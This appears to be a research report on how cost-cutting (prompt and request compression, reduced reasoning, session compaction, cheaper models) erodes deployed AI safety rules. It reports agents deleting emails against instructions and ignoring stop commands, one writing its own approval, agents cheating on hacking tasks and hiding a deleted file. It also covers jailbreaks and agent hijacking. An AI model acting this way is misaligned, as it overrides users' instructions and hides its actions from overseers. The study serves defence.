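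The choice of what to discard also matters in models that read images. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) tested eight ways of dropping tokens to save computation. Methods that kept the tokens most relevant to the user's text did the most damage to safety on average, although the models remained just as useful for ordinary tasks. Usefulness collapsed only when the software removed more than 95% of the tokens. Dropping tokens at random preserved safety, so the problem was mainly how the software scored importance, which missed what the models needed to recognise harm.

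Compression can also weaken refusals that come from training. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) compressed the user's request instead of the rules. An encoder turned the request into a compact set of vectors (lists of numbers), and the model answered from those alone. With one encoder, the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 refused fell from 62.8% to 10.9%. With another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 36.5%. Llama-2-7B-Chat's fell much less, from 97.4% to 85.9%.

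The models still understood the requests, since their harmful answers were on topic. Nguyen and Lin trace the failure to the encoders' training, which rewards them for preserving a text's meaning but not for preserving the features that trigger a refusal. An internal signal associated with refusing was strong when the models read the original text but collapsed when they read the compressed version.

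Their repair adds a correction to each compressed vector m_k:

new m_k = m_k + α × p_k × Δ_k

Δ_k is the average change in that vector when a request comes with a note that it violates safety guidelines, p_k is the estimated probability that the vector encodes something harmful, and α sets the strength of the correction. At the strongest setting, Mistral's refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 16.5% to 57.5%, the same rate as without compression.

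This experiment is close to a worst case because the models are small and old, and existing systems usually compress long documents but leave the user's question as ordinary text. It still matters for a deployer who drops a rule because the model "would refuse anyway" and then adds compression, which could make the model less likely to refuse.

Compression can also improve safety when it is designed to. Attackers often pad a harmful request with distracting text to get past a model's training. *SecurityLingua* (2025) uses a compressor built to strip out that padding and expose the actual request.

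### Shorter reasoning

AWS's guidance also recommends strict limits on output length. On Opus, an output token costs a hundred times as much as a cached input token, so a deployer can save far more by shortening the model's reasoning than by shortening its rules.

Reducing a model's reasoning to save money can make its responses less safe. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort on harmful requests hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. At low effort, it wrote an average of 311 characters of reasoning and responded safely 7% of the time. These figures rose to 1,949 characters and 60% at medium effort, and to 3,884 characters and 76% at high effort. Most of the failures at low effort occurred because the model didn't recognise that the assembled request was harmful.

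High reasoning effort uses roughly 900 more tokens than low effort, which would cost about 1.8 cents at Opus's output price. That is more than twice what the shop pays to send its whole specification at full price, and about 45 times what it pays with caching. A deployer trying to save money therefore has a much stronger incentive to turn down the reasoning than to delete the rules, and someone inspecting the prompt would see no change.

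Training a model to reason more briefly has less predictable effects. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on Qwen3-8B. It used the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and a second test, AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multi-step task the model completes.

| Method | Safe responses on HarmBench | Average tokens on HarmBench | AgentHarm completion |
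|---|---|---|---|
| No shortening | 68.8% | 682 | 55.5% |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 553 | 61.7% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 505 | 61.3% |
| "Be concise" in the system prompt | 63.0% | 880 | 52.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 | 54.3% |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 648 | 55.4% |

L1 trains a model to control the length of its reasoning. It lowered the model's safety score on HarmBench by about ten points, while TokenSkip produced equally short responses and lowered the score by only 3.5 points. With 400 requests, a difference of three or four points could be chance. L1 also raised the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test by one to two points, so a deployer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

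The instruction to be concise made the model write 29% more on HarmBench and give fewer safe responses. On AgentHarm, the model did slightly better with the instruction than without it.

Preference training uses pairs of answers in which the shorter one is also the better one. On a different model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, preference training cut the average length on HarmBench from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%. Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't have to be less safe. Zeng and colleagues suggest that some methods may overwrite a model's safety training or remove the steps in which it would have identified the harm, but they haven't tested either explanation.

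### The case for fewer rules

Experiments support the argument that models follow short lists of rules better. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while obeying between 10 and 160 rules. The rules covered things like length, paragraph count, and words to include or avoid, and a program checked each one. The table shows how often three of the models obeyed every rule.

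| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Multiplying success rates, as Marcovitz does, explains part of this fall, but it predicts that Sonnet 5 would still obey all 40 rules about 77% of the time. The actual figure is 24%, which implies that its reliability on a single rule fell from about 99.4% to 96.5%, if failures are independent. Extra rules seem to make the existing ones less effective, and token discounts do not prevent this.

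*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found a similar pattern across several models. As instructions were added, the models became steadily less likely to follow all of them, while their success rate on individual instructions fell much less. Models that check other models' compliance have the same difficulty. In *DynaGuard* (2025), the open-weight model Qwen3 became less accurate at judging whether a conversation followed a policy as policies grew from one rule to more than 40.

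Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to measure the limit. He had GPT-4o mini copy out meaningless text while replacing certain words with others, and counted each replacement as one rule. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit dropped to 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is an old model, so its limits don't necessarily apply to current ones.

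These tests probably exaggerate the problem for safety rules. All of Eliav's rules applied to every essay, whereas most of the shop's rules are irrelevant to most conversations. A model that can't follow 40 rules in one essay may still follow the one that matters when a customer asks about a recalled heater. Many safety rules are also prohibitions. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, models that had to do a difficult task at the same time got worse at following instructions about form, but how well they followed prohibitions barely changed. However, another study in the same review used the real instructions of working agents, and even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

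Long documents and histories can also interfere with a model's answers. Eliav found that models recalled facts from a text almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens and much less reliably beyond 128,000. The shop's specification adds almost nothing to a text of that length.

A longer prompt is sometimes safer. Kutomanov describes an experiment with conversations of up to 20 turns in which repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22 points. Price could matter here, because a reminder at the end is not cached and is billed at full price. On Opus, repeating the address rule at the end of every call would cost the shop twenty times as much as the cached copy at the top.

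### Which cuts do harm

Removing contradictions and duplicated text is probably harmless and may help. Of the 407 prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected, 286 included instructions to be both brief and thorough, and 85 included instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. Software found these pairs by matching phrases, so some of the paired instructions may apply to different situations, but many prompts still seem to need cleaning up.

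Removing formatting is usually harmless too. Eliav found that headings and bullet points used 26% more tokens than plain text for the same facts, and that no model followed rules reliably better with them. The exception was long reference material. When given about 128,000 tokens of it, Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of questions correctly from plain text, compared with at least 82% from the other formats.

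Rewording a rule by hand should be safe if its conditions and exceptions survive. Deleting a general warning about openly harmful requests is a modest risk on a well-trained model. But if the deleted rule is one that only the deployer could know, such as the refund limit, the protection is lost unless ordinary software also enforces it. Automatic compression is risky wherever it can change or remove the rules, and Defra's Oreo arrangement is a cheap precaution. Reduced reasoning is the hardest cut to judge from the outside because its effect varies so much with the method and the model.

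A deployer can test a particular cut, but only with cases chosen for the purpose. The shop's address rule matters so rarely that a random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably include none that test it. Suppose the shop wrote 59 conversations in which someone tries to get a former partner's address. If the assistant passed all of them with the shortened prompt, the shop could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of such conversations. The test would cost about $10 (eight calls per conversation at 2.2 cents each), plus the time to write it. The shop would need to repeat it whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

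## How safety rules are lost when a long session is summarised

Even when a deployer keeps all of its safety rules, an agent can lose them through compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. The summary often leaves out rules that the agent had been following. One reason to compact is to save money, but keeping a rule costs so little that price can't explain why summaries leave rules out.

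### From a full history to a summary

Compaction begins when the number of tokens in a session passes a limit. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, a guide to its software for running agents, gives a default limit of 90% of the context window. The testing software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the same figure, and Coder, which makes tools for coding agents, uses 70%. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens for Claude models, which is 15% of a million-token window. The 50-call agent from the earlier examples finishes at 76,500 tokens and would reach that limit only if it continued to a 99th call.

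The software then prompts a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reproduces two sets of instructions for this step. Anthropic's default calls for whatever would help the model continue the task, such as the current state and the next steps, and doesn't mention rules. The other set, from OpenClaw, includes a heading for constraints and preferences. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to accounts such as email.

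Finally, the software discards the old messages. Later calls contain the system prompt, the summary and, in some products, the latest messages word for word. OpenClaw keeps 20,000 tokens of recent messages by default, according to its *Compaction behavior and settings*.

Summarising keeps very little of the older text. In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times as long as the text that replaced them. Summaries also stay about the same length however much they cover. One model's summaries averaged 672 tokens for 10,000-token histories and 857 tokens for 100,000-token ones, so the summary of a longer session had to cover ten times as much material, including any rules, in only slightly more space.

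A summary can easily leave out a standing rule. Suppose the shop's customer gives her warning about the old address in her second message, then spends an afternoon sorting out orders. By the time the software compacts the session, the warning is old and none of the unfinished work depends on it. If the summary omitted the warning, the assistant would work just as well until someone asked for the address.

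Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that models keep what they need to continue a task and lose rules because those are needed only to continue it correctly. Their evidence from 44 real coding sessions fits this explanation. They used language models to extract 269 instructions that were still in force just before summarisation and to check which ones the summary preserved. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

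Rules stated early in a session are the most likely to be lost in a summary, and a deployer's rules usually come at the start. When Wang and colleagues put a rule at the start of a long tool-using session, one summariser kept it 36% of the time, compared with 57% for rules in the middle and 80% for rules at the end.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described the best-known case on social media in February 2026, in posts reproduced by Willison (2026). Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots show it running commands to trash every email older than a certain date that wasn't on a list to keep. Within a few minutes she asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone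 and had to run to the computer.

Yue said that the same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to her. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports, in text marked as AI-generated, that hundreds of emails were deleted.

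Yue wasn't sure of the whole explanation. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. Compaction explains why an instruction that worked on a small inbox could fail on a large one, but not why the agent continued after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. On this account, the size of the inbox triggered the compaction, and price had no obvious part in it.

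### How many rules disappear

Wang and colleagues tested 15 user instructions, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder" and a request to use metric units. They put each instruction in the first message of 150 long histories, 50 each of tool use, online research and ordinary chat. After compaction, a language model judged whether the instruction was still there. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

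On average, only 17% of the instructions survived, but the figure varied enormously. The table shows six of the eight methods tested.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's instructions | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's instructions | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
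| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's instructions | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's instructions | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The first two methods could hardly have kept an early instruction, and excluding them raises the average to about 23%. The chat histories were also unusually hard, because each joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics. A human summariser might well assume that an instruction from the first conversation had lapsed, although the instruction said it applied for the rest of the session.

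Instructions that people had written into real software requests survived summarising only slightly more often. Wang and colleagues took 126 such instructions from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems, along with the long sessions in which agents worked on the requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions.

In Salle and colleagues' study of real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of instructions, or about 75% according to a second judge. The studies' results probably differ partly because they counted different kinds of instructions. More than a third of those in Salle and colleagues' study described features to build, a kind that summaries rarely lose. The studies also used different models and software, so neither study's results apply to all products.

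More rules are lost as software summarises the same session repeatedly. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy that they could run but not read. The first message contained three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule could not be recovered once it had been left out.

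The models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist in these summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. These models are no longer current, and the differences between them suggest that newer ones could do better.

Shorter summaries preserve safety rules less often. When Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, reduced the permitted length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

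### What agents do without the rule

Losing a rule matters only if it changes what the agent does. Chen tested whether it does with nine rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company and never spending more than $100. Each session began with a rule, continued with harmless work, and ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Software then checked the agent's final action.

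Chen ran 1,323 sessions on seven models under several conditions. With the full history, no agent broke a rule. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that never received the rule did what it forbade 47% of the time.

In compacted sessions from five of the models, agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary (90 sessions), but broke 38% of the rules that were missing from it (315 sessions). Some of these sessions contained text designed to make the summary omit the rules, and anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try this.

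A more direct test on GLM-5.1 supports the same explanation. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to zero. There were also no violations with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't responsible.

How often an agent breaks rules depends more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A deployer who tests only the agent and later switches summarisers could therefore get very different results.

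Compaction weakened company-specific rules the most. It raised violations by 67 percentage points for a rule to write emails only in English, 62 for the rule against emailing outsiders, and 43 for the spending limit. It did not affect whether agents disclosed a customer's social security number or switched off audit logging, because the models refused those requests anyway. On average, violations rose by 50 points for company rules and 6 for norms the models had learned in training. General privacy training might give the shop's rule on addresses some protection, but probably not enough when a former husband says he is collecting a parcel.

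Chen's results show that tight summaries can lose safety rules, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because Chen forced compaction on fairly short histories. The problem did appear in existing software, though. With the standard summariser from LangMem, a toolkit for agent memory, DeepSeek broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs.

Wang and colleagues recreated something close to Yue's case. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and told it to suggest deletions but not to act without approval. The software compacted the session at 100,000 tokens. They ran 20 sessions up to compaction and continued each in five ways, so the resulting 100 sessions weren't independent trials. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

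The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and two of those had deletions. There were deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the instruction out. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. Preserving a rule therefore helps a lot but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

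Salle and colleagues found much weaker evidence of harm. In their program-building task, before the next compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the rules missing from the summary and 0.3% of the rules still in it, a gap that could easily be chance. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 missing instructions that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), which could also be chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, compaction couldn't have caused most of the cheating, because 10 of the 12 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction.

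These findings are compatible. Chen always ended with a request that conflicted with the rule, and Wang and colleagues gave their agent an inbox full of things to delete. In ordinary work, though, a rule may not matter for thousands of steps. Losing the shop's address rule would usually have no effect, but would occasionally put someone in danger.

### Why a deployer may not notice

Task scores are a poor way to detect the loss of safety rules. Salle and colleagues compacted sessions at limits from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and measured how well agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small models. The limit made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. Yet on the program-building task, the same kind of summaries were losing the rules against cheating.

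The agents could recover most other information because their work was saved in files. After compaction, an agent can reread its code to find out what it has built, but the rule against using the internet isn't in the code. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, was a partial exception. Its score for reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when the software compacted most often, so its deployer might have noticed that something was wrong.

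Salle and colleagues rescored the runs on two of the tasks, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average however often the software had compacted the session, but the stricter scores fell from 0.03 below average with no compactions to 0.28 below with 32 or more. Ordinary scores can therefore hide rule-breaking, so a test has to check for it directly. The results don't show that compaction caused the drop, because runs with more compactions were also longer and offered more chances to cheat.

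OpenClaw now audits its summaries for structure, unanswered requests, and exact details such as identifiers, but its documentation doesn't list standing rules among the checks. Docker lets users read the latest summary word for word, so they can quickly check whether a particular rule is still there.

### Ways to keep a rule

The simplest protection is to put rules in the system prompt, if the software resends it after compaction. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a preserved system message. It raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

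Some rules saved in files can still be lost in compaction. Anthropic's *context window*, a guide to its Claude Code agent, explains that the agent reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain folders load into the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction then summarises them with everything else. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must last into the main file. VelvetShark's *openclaw memory masterclass*, by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, gives similar advice and adds that "prompts aren't enforcement." An approval step built into the email software would have stopped both Yue's agent and the one in the inbox experiment, whatever their summaries contained.

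For rules outside the system prompt, Chen tested pinning, in which the software keeps a separate copy of the rule and puts it back word for word after each compaction. Violations fell to zero on all seven models. With pinning, the agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

The pinned text was about 47 tokens long. Sending it to Opus 5.5 costs $0.0002 per call at the full input price and about a thousandth of a cent with caching. Chen counts the cost once per compaction, but a deployer pays it on every later call because the rule stays in the context.

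Pinning works only for rules that someone can identify and quote. A later message falsely presented as the operator's can also override a pinned rule, which happened in 17% of Chen's test runs. Labelling the rule as one that conversation can't override reduced this to 10%.

Another approach is to exempt the opening message from compaction. Chen found no violations with a method that keeps the oldest turn, compared with 26% for ordinary summaries and 38% for keeping only recent messages. This approach doesn't need software that recognises rules, but it protects only the first message, so it would not have protected the warning that the shop's customer gave in the second.

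Keeping everything the user wrote would preserve any safety rules she stated. Wang and colleagues' tool-using histories had only nine user messages per 100,000 tokens, because the agent and its tools produced most of the text. Those messages would take up 1,800 tokens if each were 200 tokens long. The chat histories had 257 user messages, which at the same length would fill about half the history and leave much less to compact.

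Asking the summariser to preserve rules helps, but most can still be lost. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to Anthropic's default instructions, the share of rules kept in chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b, and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Wang and colleagues got much better results with a separate extractor, a small open-weight model that read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting instruction to a list. The software attached the list to the summary after compaction. The extractor caught 90% to 95% of instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The test offered two possible answers, so 54% is little better than guessing.

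The extractor was weakest on instructions about what actions an agent may take, which are often the most important for safety. It missed about 12% of them. It also extracts instructions only from the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent had opened. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor only adds to its list, so a deployer would need another way to remove instructions that a user withdraws.

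An extractor should be cheap to run. If each check used 1,500 tokens on Haiku 5.5, checking all 257 messages in a long chat would cost about four cents.

### How much of the loss is about money

Some software makers recommend compaction as a way to save money. Docker tells users to lower the limit if they want requests to be "smaller and cheaper," and suggests using a cheaper model for the summary. Coder puts its compaction setting under a tab called "Costs." An earlier Anthropic guide, *Manage costs effectively*, lists compaction first among its ways to use fewer tokens.

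A deployer can reasonably compact a session to save money even when the window isn't full. Suppose the agent from the earlier examples keeps working for 600 calls on Opus 5.5. Its history reaches about 900,000 tokens, which still fits in the window. With caching, the run costs about $65, including $54 for rereading the history. If the software compacts the session every time it reaches 150,000 tokens, the run costs about $20, a saving of $45. The $20 includes roughly 28 cents for six summaries of 850 tokens each, assuming the summariser can read the history from the cache.

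But a deployer can save that $45 without losing any rules. Pinning a 47-token rule for all 600 calls would cost about half a cent with caching and 11 cents without. Pinning the shop's whole 2,000-token specification would cost 24 cents with caching. Lengthening the summary from 15 words to 300 would add about 1.5 cents per compaction, counting both writing it and sending it with about 100 later calls. In Chen's tests, the same change cut violations from 28% to 7%.

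Cost can still make the loss more likely by encouraging earlier compaction. The 600-call agent would need no summaries if it used its full window, but six if its software compacted at 150,000 tokens. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest limit and two at the highest. Chen found that violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Shorter histories are easier to summarise faithfully, which partly offsets this, but Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so they can't say which effect is larger over a whole session.

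A summariser's price is a poor guide to how many rules it loses. In Chen's tests, agents working from Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries broke rules 47% to 60% of the time, while those working from GLM-5.1's did so 7% to 13% of the time. A cheaper model doesn't always save money either. Summarising a 150,000-token history with Haiku 5.5 would cost about 7.7 cents, because Haiku can't use Opus's cache and the prompt is long enough to trigger its higher price. Opus could do the same job for about 4.7 cents by reading the history from its own cache.

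Deployers also compact sessions for reasons other than cost. Yue's session apparently outgrew its context window, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends compaction to stay within the window and protect quality, without mentioning cost.

Paying to keep the full history may not protect the rule well. Wang and colleagues let a model act freely on requests that tested six of their instructions. Excluding unclear responses, the model complied with the instruction 28% of the time when it had never received it and 32% when it had only the summary. It complied 73% of the time with the full 100,000-token history, and 99.7% when the one-sentence instruction was repeated after the summary.

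In all three studies, researchers chose when to compact, so the results can't show how often real deployers compact to save money. But at these prices, a deployer who understood the problem would be unlikely to give up a rule to save half a cent. Software defaults are a more likely explanation for lost rules. OpenClaw can reinsert sections of its main instruction file after compaction, but only if the user turns this on. Anthropic's default instructions for summaries don't mention rules, and developers who want something different have to write their own.

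Changing a default takes a developer's time, and an hour of that time costs more than pinning one rule through thousands of long sessions, so small deployers are likely to keep the default settings. Cheaper tokens would give them less reason to compact early, but wouldn't affect what the summary keeps. The companies that make agent software could protect many more rules by turning pinning on by default.

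## What changes when a deployer moves to a cheaper model or host

Switching to a cheaper model usually saves more than shortening the prompt, and the deployer can keep all its safety rules. Suppose each call to the hypothetical shop's assistant includes the 2,000-token specification and 6,000 tokens of other input, and produces a 500-token reply. Without caching, the shop would pay about $100,800 a month on Opus 5.5. Deleting the specification would save $19,200, while keeping it and moving to Haiku 5.5 would save about $98,000. But the new model may follow the rules less reliably, and the shop may lose protections that were never in its prompt.

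### What carries over and what doesn't

The shop would start by copying its system prompt and tool descriptions, but the new model may not accept them in the same places. For example, the shop may currently add its recall rule only when a customer mentions a heater. If the new model accepts system instructions only at the start of a conversation, the shop will have to include the rule there every time.

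Some of the prompt will reflect how the old model behaved. Developers often add a sentence because a model made a particular mistake, and delete one because the model behaves well without it. An unnecessary addition does little harm on the new model, but a missing instruction can be dangerous. If the shop had deleted a warning about recalled heaters because Opus was careful anyway, a less careful replacement would run without that warning.

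Companies that sell closed models, which customers can use but not download, may run safety software outside the model. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with closed American models, it tested the American ones with these "system-level safeguards" switched off. A deployer who downloads a model gets none of its developer's outside software and has to follow the model's licence instead of a provider's usage policy. A third-party host may have its own filters and usage rules, so a deployer would need to ask each host what it screens and whether it blocks bad requests or only records them.

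How much changes depends on the kind of move.

| Move | Model's training | Provider's filters and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model from the same provider | Different | Usually similar |
| Open-weight model on a third-party host | Different | The host's, if it has any |
| Automatic routing to the cheapest model | May vary from call to call | May vary from call to call |
| Compressed copy of the same model | Mostly the same, depending on the method | Depends on who hosts it |

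Routing software picks a model for each request, typically sending easy-looking requests to cheaper models. But a request can look easy and still be risky. "Which address is my parcel going to?" takes one lookup to answer, but the customer's former husband might be the one asking. Suppose the router sends 80% of such questions to a model that breaks the address rule 5% of the time, and the rest to one that breaks it 0.1% of the time. The shop's overall failure rate on these questions is then about 4%, and testing only the better model would miss nearly all of the failures. The shop would have to run its 59 test conversations on every model the router can choose, which would cost about 26 cents on Haiku.

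A deployer can change models without knowing it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog summary of a congressional report, this became public only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. If a shop buys a finished assistant from another company, the rules in its unchanged prompt could end up running on a different model.

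### How strongly price moves deployers

Some companies openly say they switched to save money. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the crypto company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese models, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi. According to Fortune (2026), the start-up Lindy reportedly dropped Anthropic altogether for DeepSeek's V4 models.

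The congressional report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China is more detailed, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. It concludes that American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models because the models are inexpensive, customizable and competitive with leading American ones. The report has a clear political standpoint. The committees' two Republican chairs wrote it, and the select committee's press release on the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says that China "is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted" to its models. The chairs are mainly concerned about dependence on China, and they want the United States to build its own cheap open-weight models. Still, their account of what the companies run comes largely from the companies.

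Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. It said that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. A deployer that can switch this quickly could change models before anyone retests the safety rules, although the report doesn't accuse DoorDash of doing so.

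Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who predicts that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost." But Airbnb took at least one precaution by running its Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States.

Usage data suggest a weaker response to price. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models through one interface. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model at half the price would get about 4% to 5% more use. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but had roughly 45% more use.

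This doesn't show what would happen if one model's price changed. Cheap models are often weaker, which reduces their use and hides part of the effect of price. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) makes the same point and treats the response to price as an open question that researchers can answer only by observing price changes within a model. It also found that customers of Anthropic's Sonnet models tended to switch between Sonnet versions rather than to other models, so moves within one provider would be the most common kind.

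Use of Chinese models has grown quickly. They averaged about 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in the year to November 2025. In one week of July 2026, they accounted for 57% of the tokens American firms used on the site, according to Gordon. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so the wider market is probably changing more slowly. Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that many companies were experimenting with open-weight models, but described them as far from the norm in large businesses.

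Aubakirova and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenRouter, had no access to the text of prompts, so their data can show that a deployer changed models but not whether the deployer kept, shortened or retested its safety rules.

An open-weight model isn't always the cheapest choice. In July, a million output tokens cost $15 on Kimi K3 and $0.87 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anthropic now charges $10 for Sonnet 5.5 and $0.50 for Haiku 5.5. A deployer on an expensive Claude model may save as much by moving to a smaller one as by moving to an open-weight model.

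### How the same rules work on another model

The same instructions can have opposite effects on different models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three prompts. The first had no rule against cheating. The second had instructions to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third had a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure.

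Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but it increased in four of the models. Some of those increases could be chance, because each model tried only 23 challenges per prompt, so one extra case of cheating adds more than four percentage points. But a deployer still can't assume that a rule that worked on one model will work on the next. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, so checking only for web searches would have made the rules look more effective than they were.

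An agent's rules also work only if it resists other people's instructions. CAISI calls an attack "agent hijacking" when it hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a website. For example, someone could send the shop a message with hidden text telling the assistant to forward a customer's address. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to hijacking than leading American ones.

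DeepSeek's models were also much easier to jailbreak (get past refusals with a specially written prompt). According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers instead of using the company's service, so a host with good filters might do better.

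Those results are from DeepSeek V3.1 and older models. DeepSeek has since released much more capable models, which may resist attacks better or worse. Chinese open-weight models also differ from one another. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust to both hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, although GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

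CAISI's results for Kimi are less useful to a deployer with its own rules, because they don't show whether the model would follow the shop's address rule. CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking with other models on ability and on a "CCP alignment score," and its preliminary tests of Kimi K3 measured hacking skill.

### Does a lower price mean less safety?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

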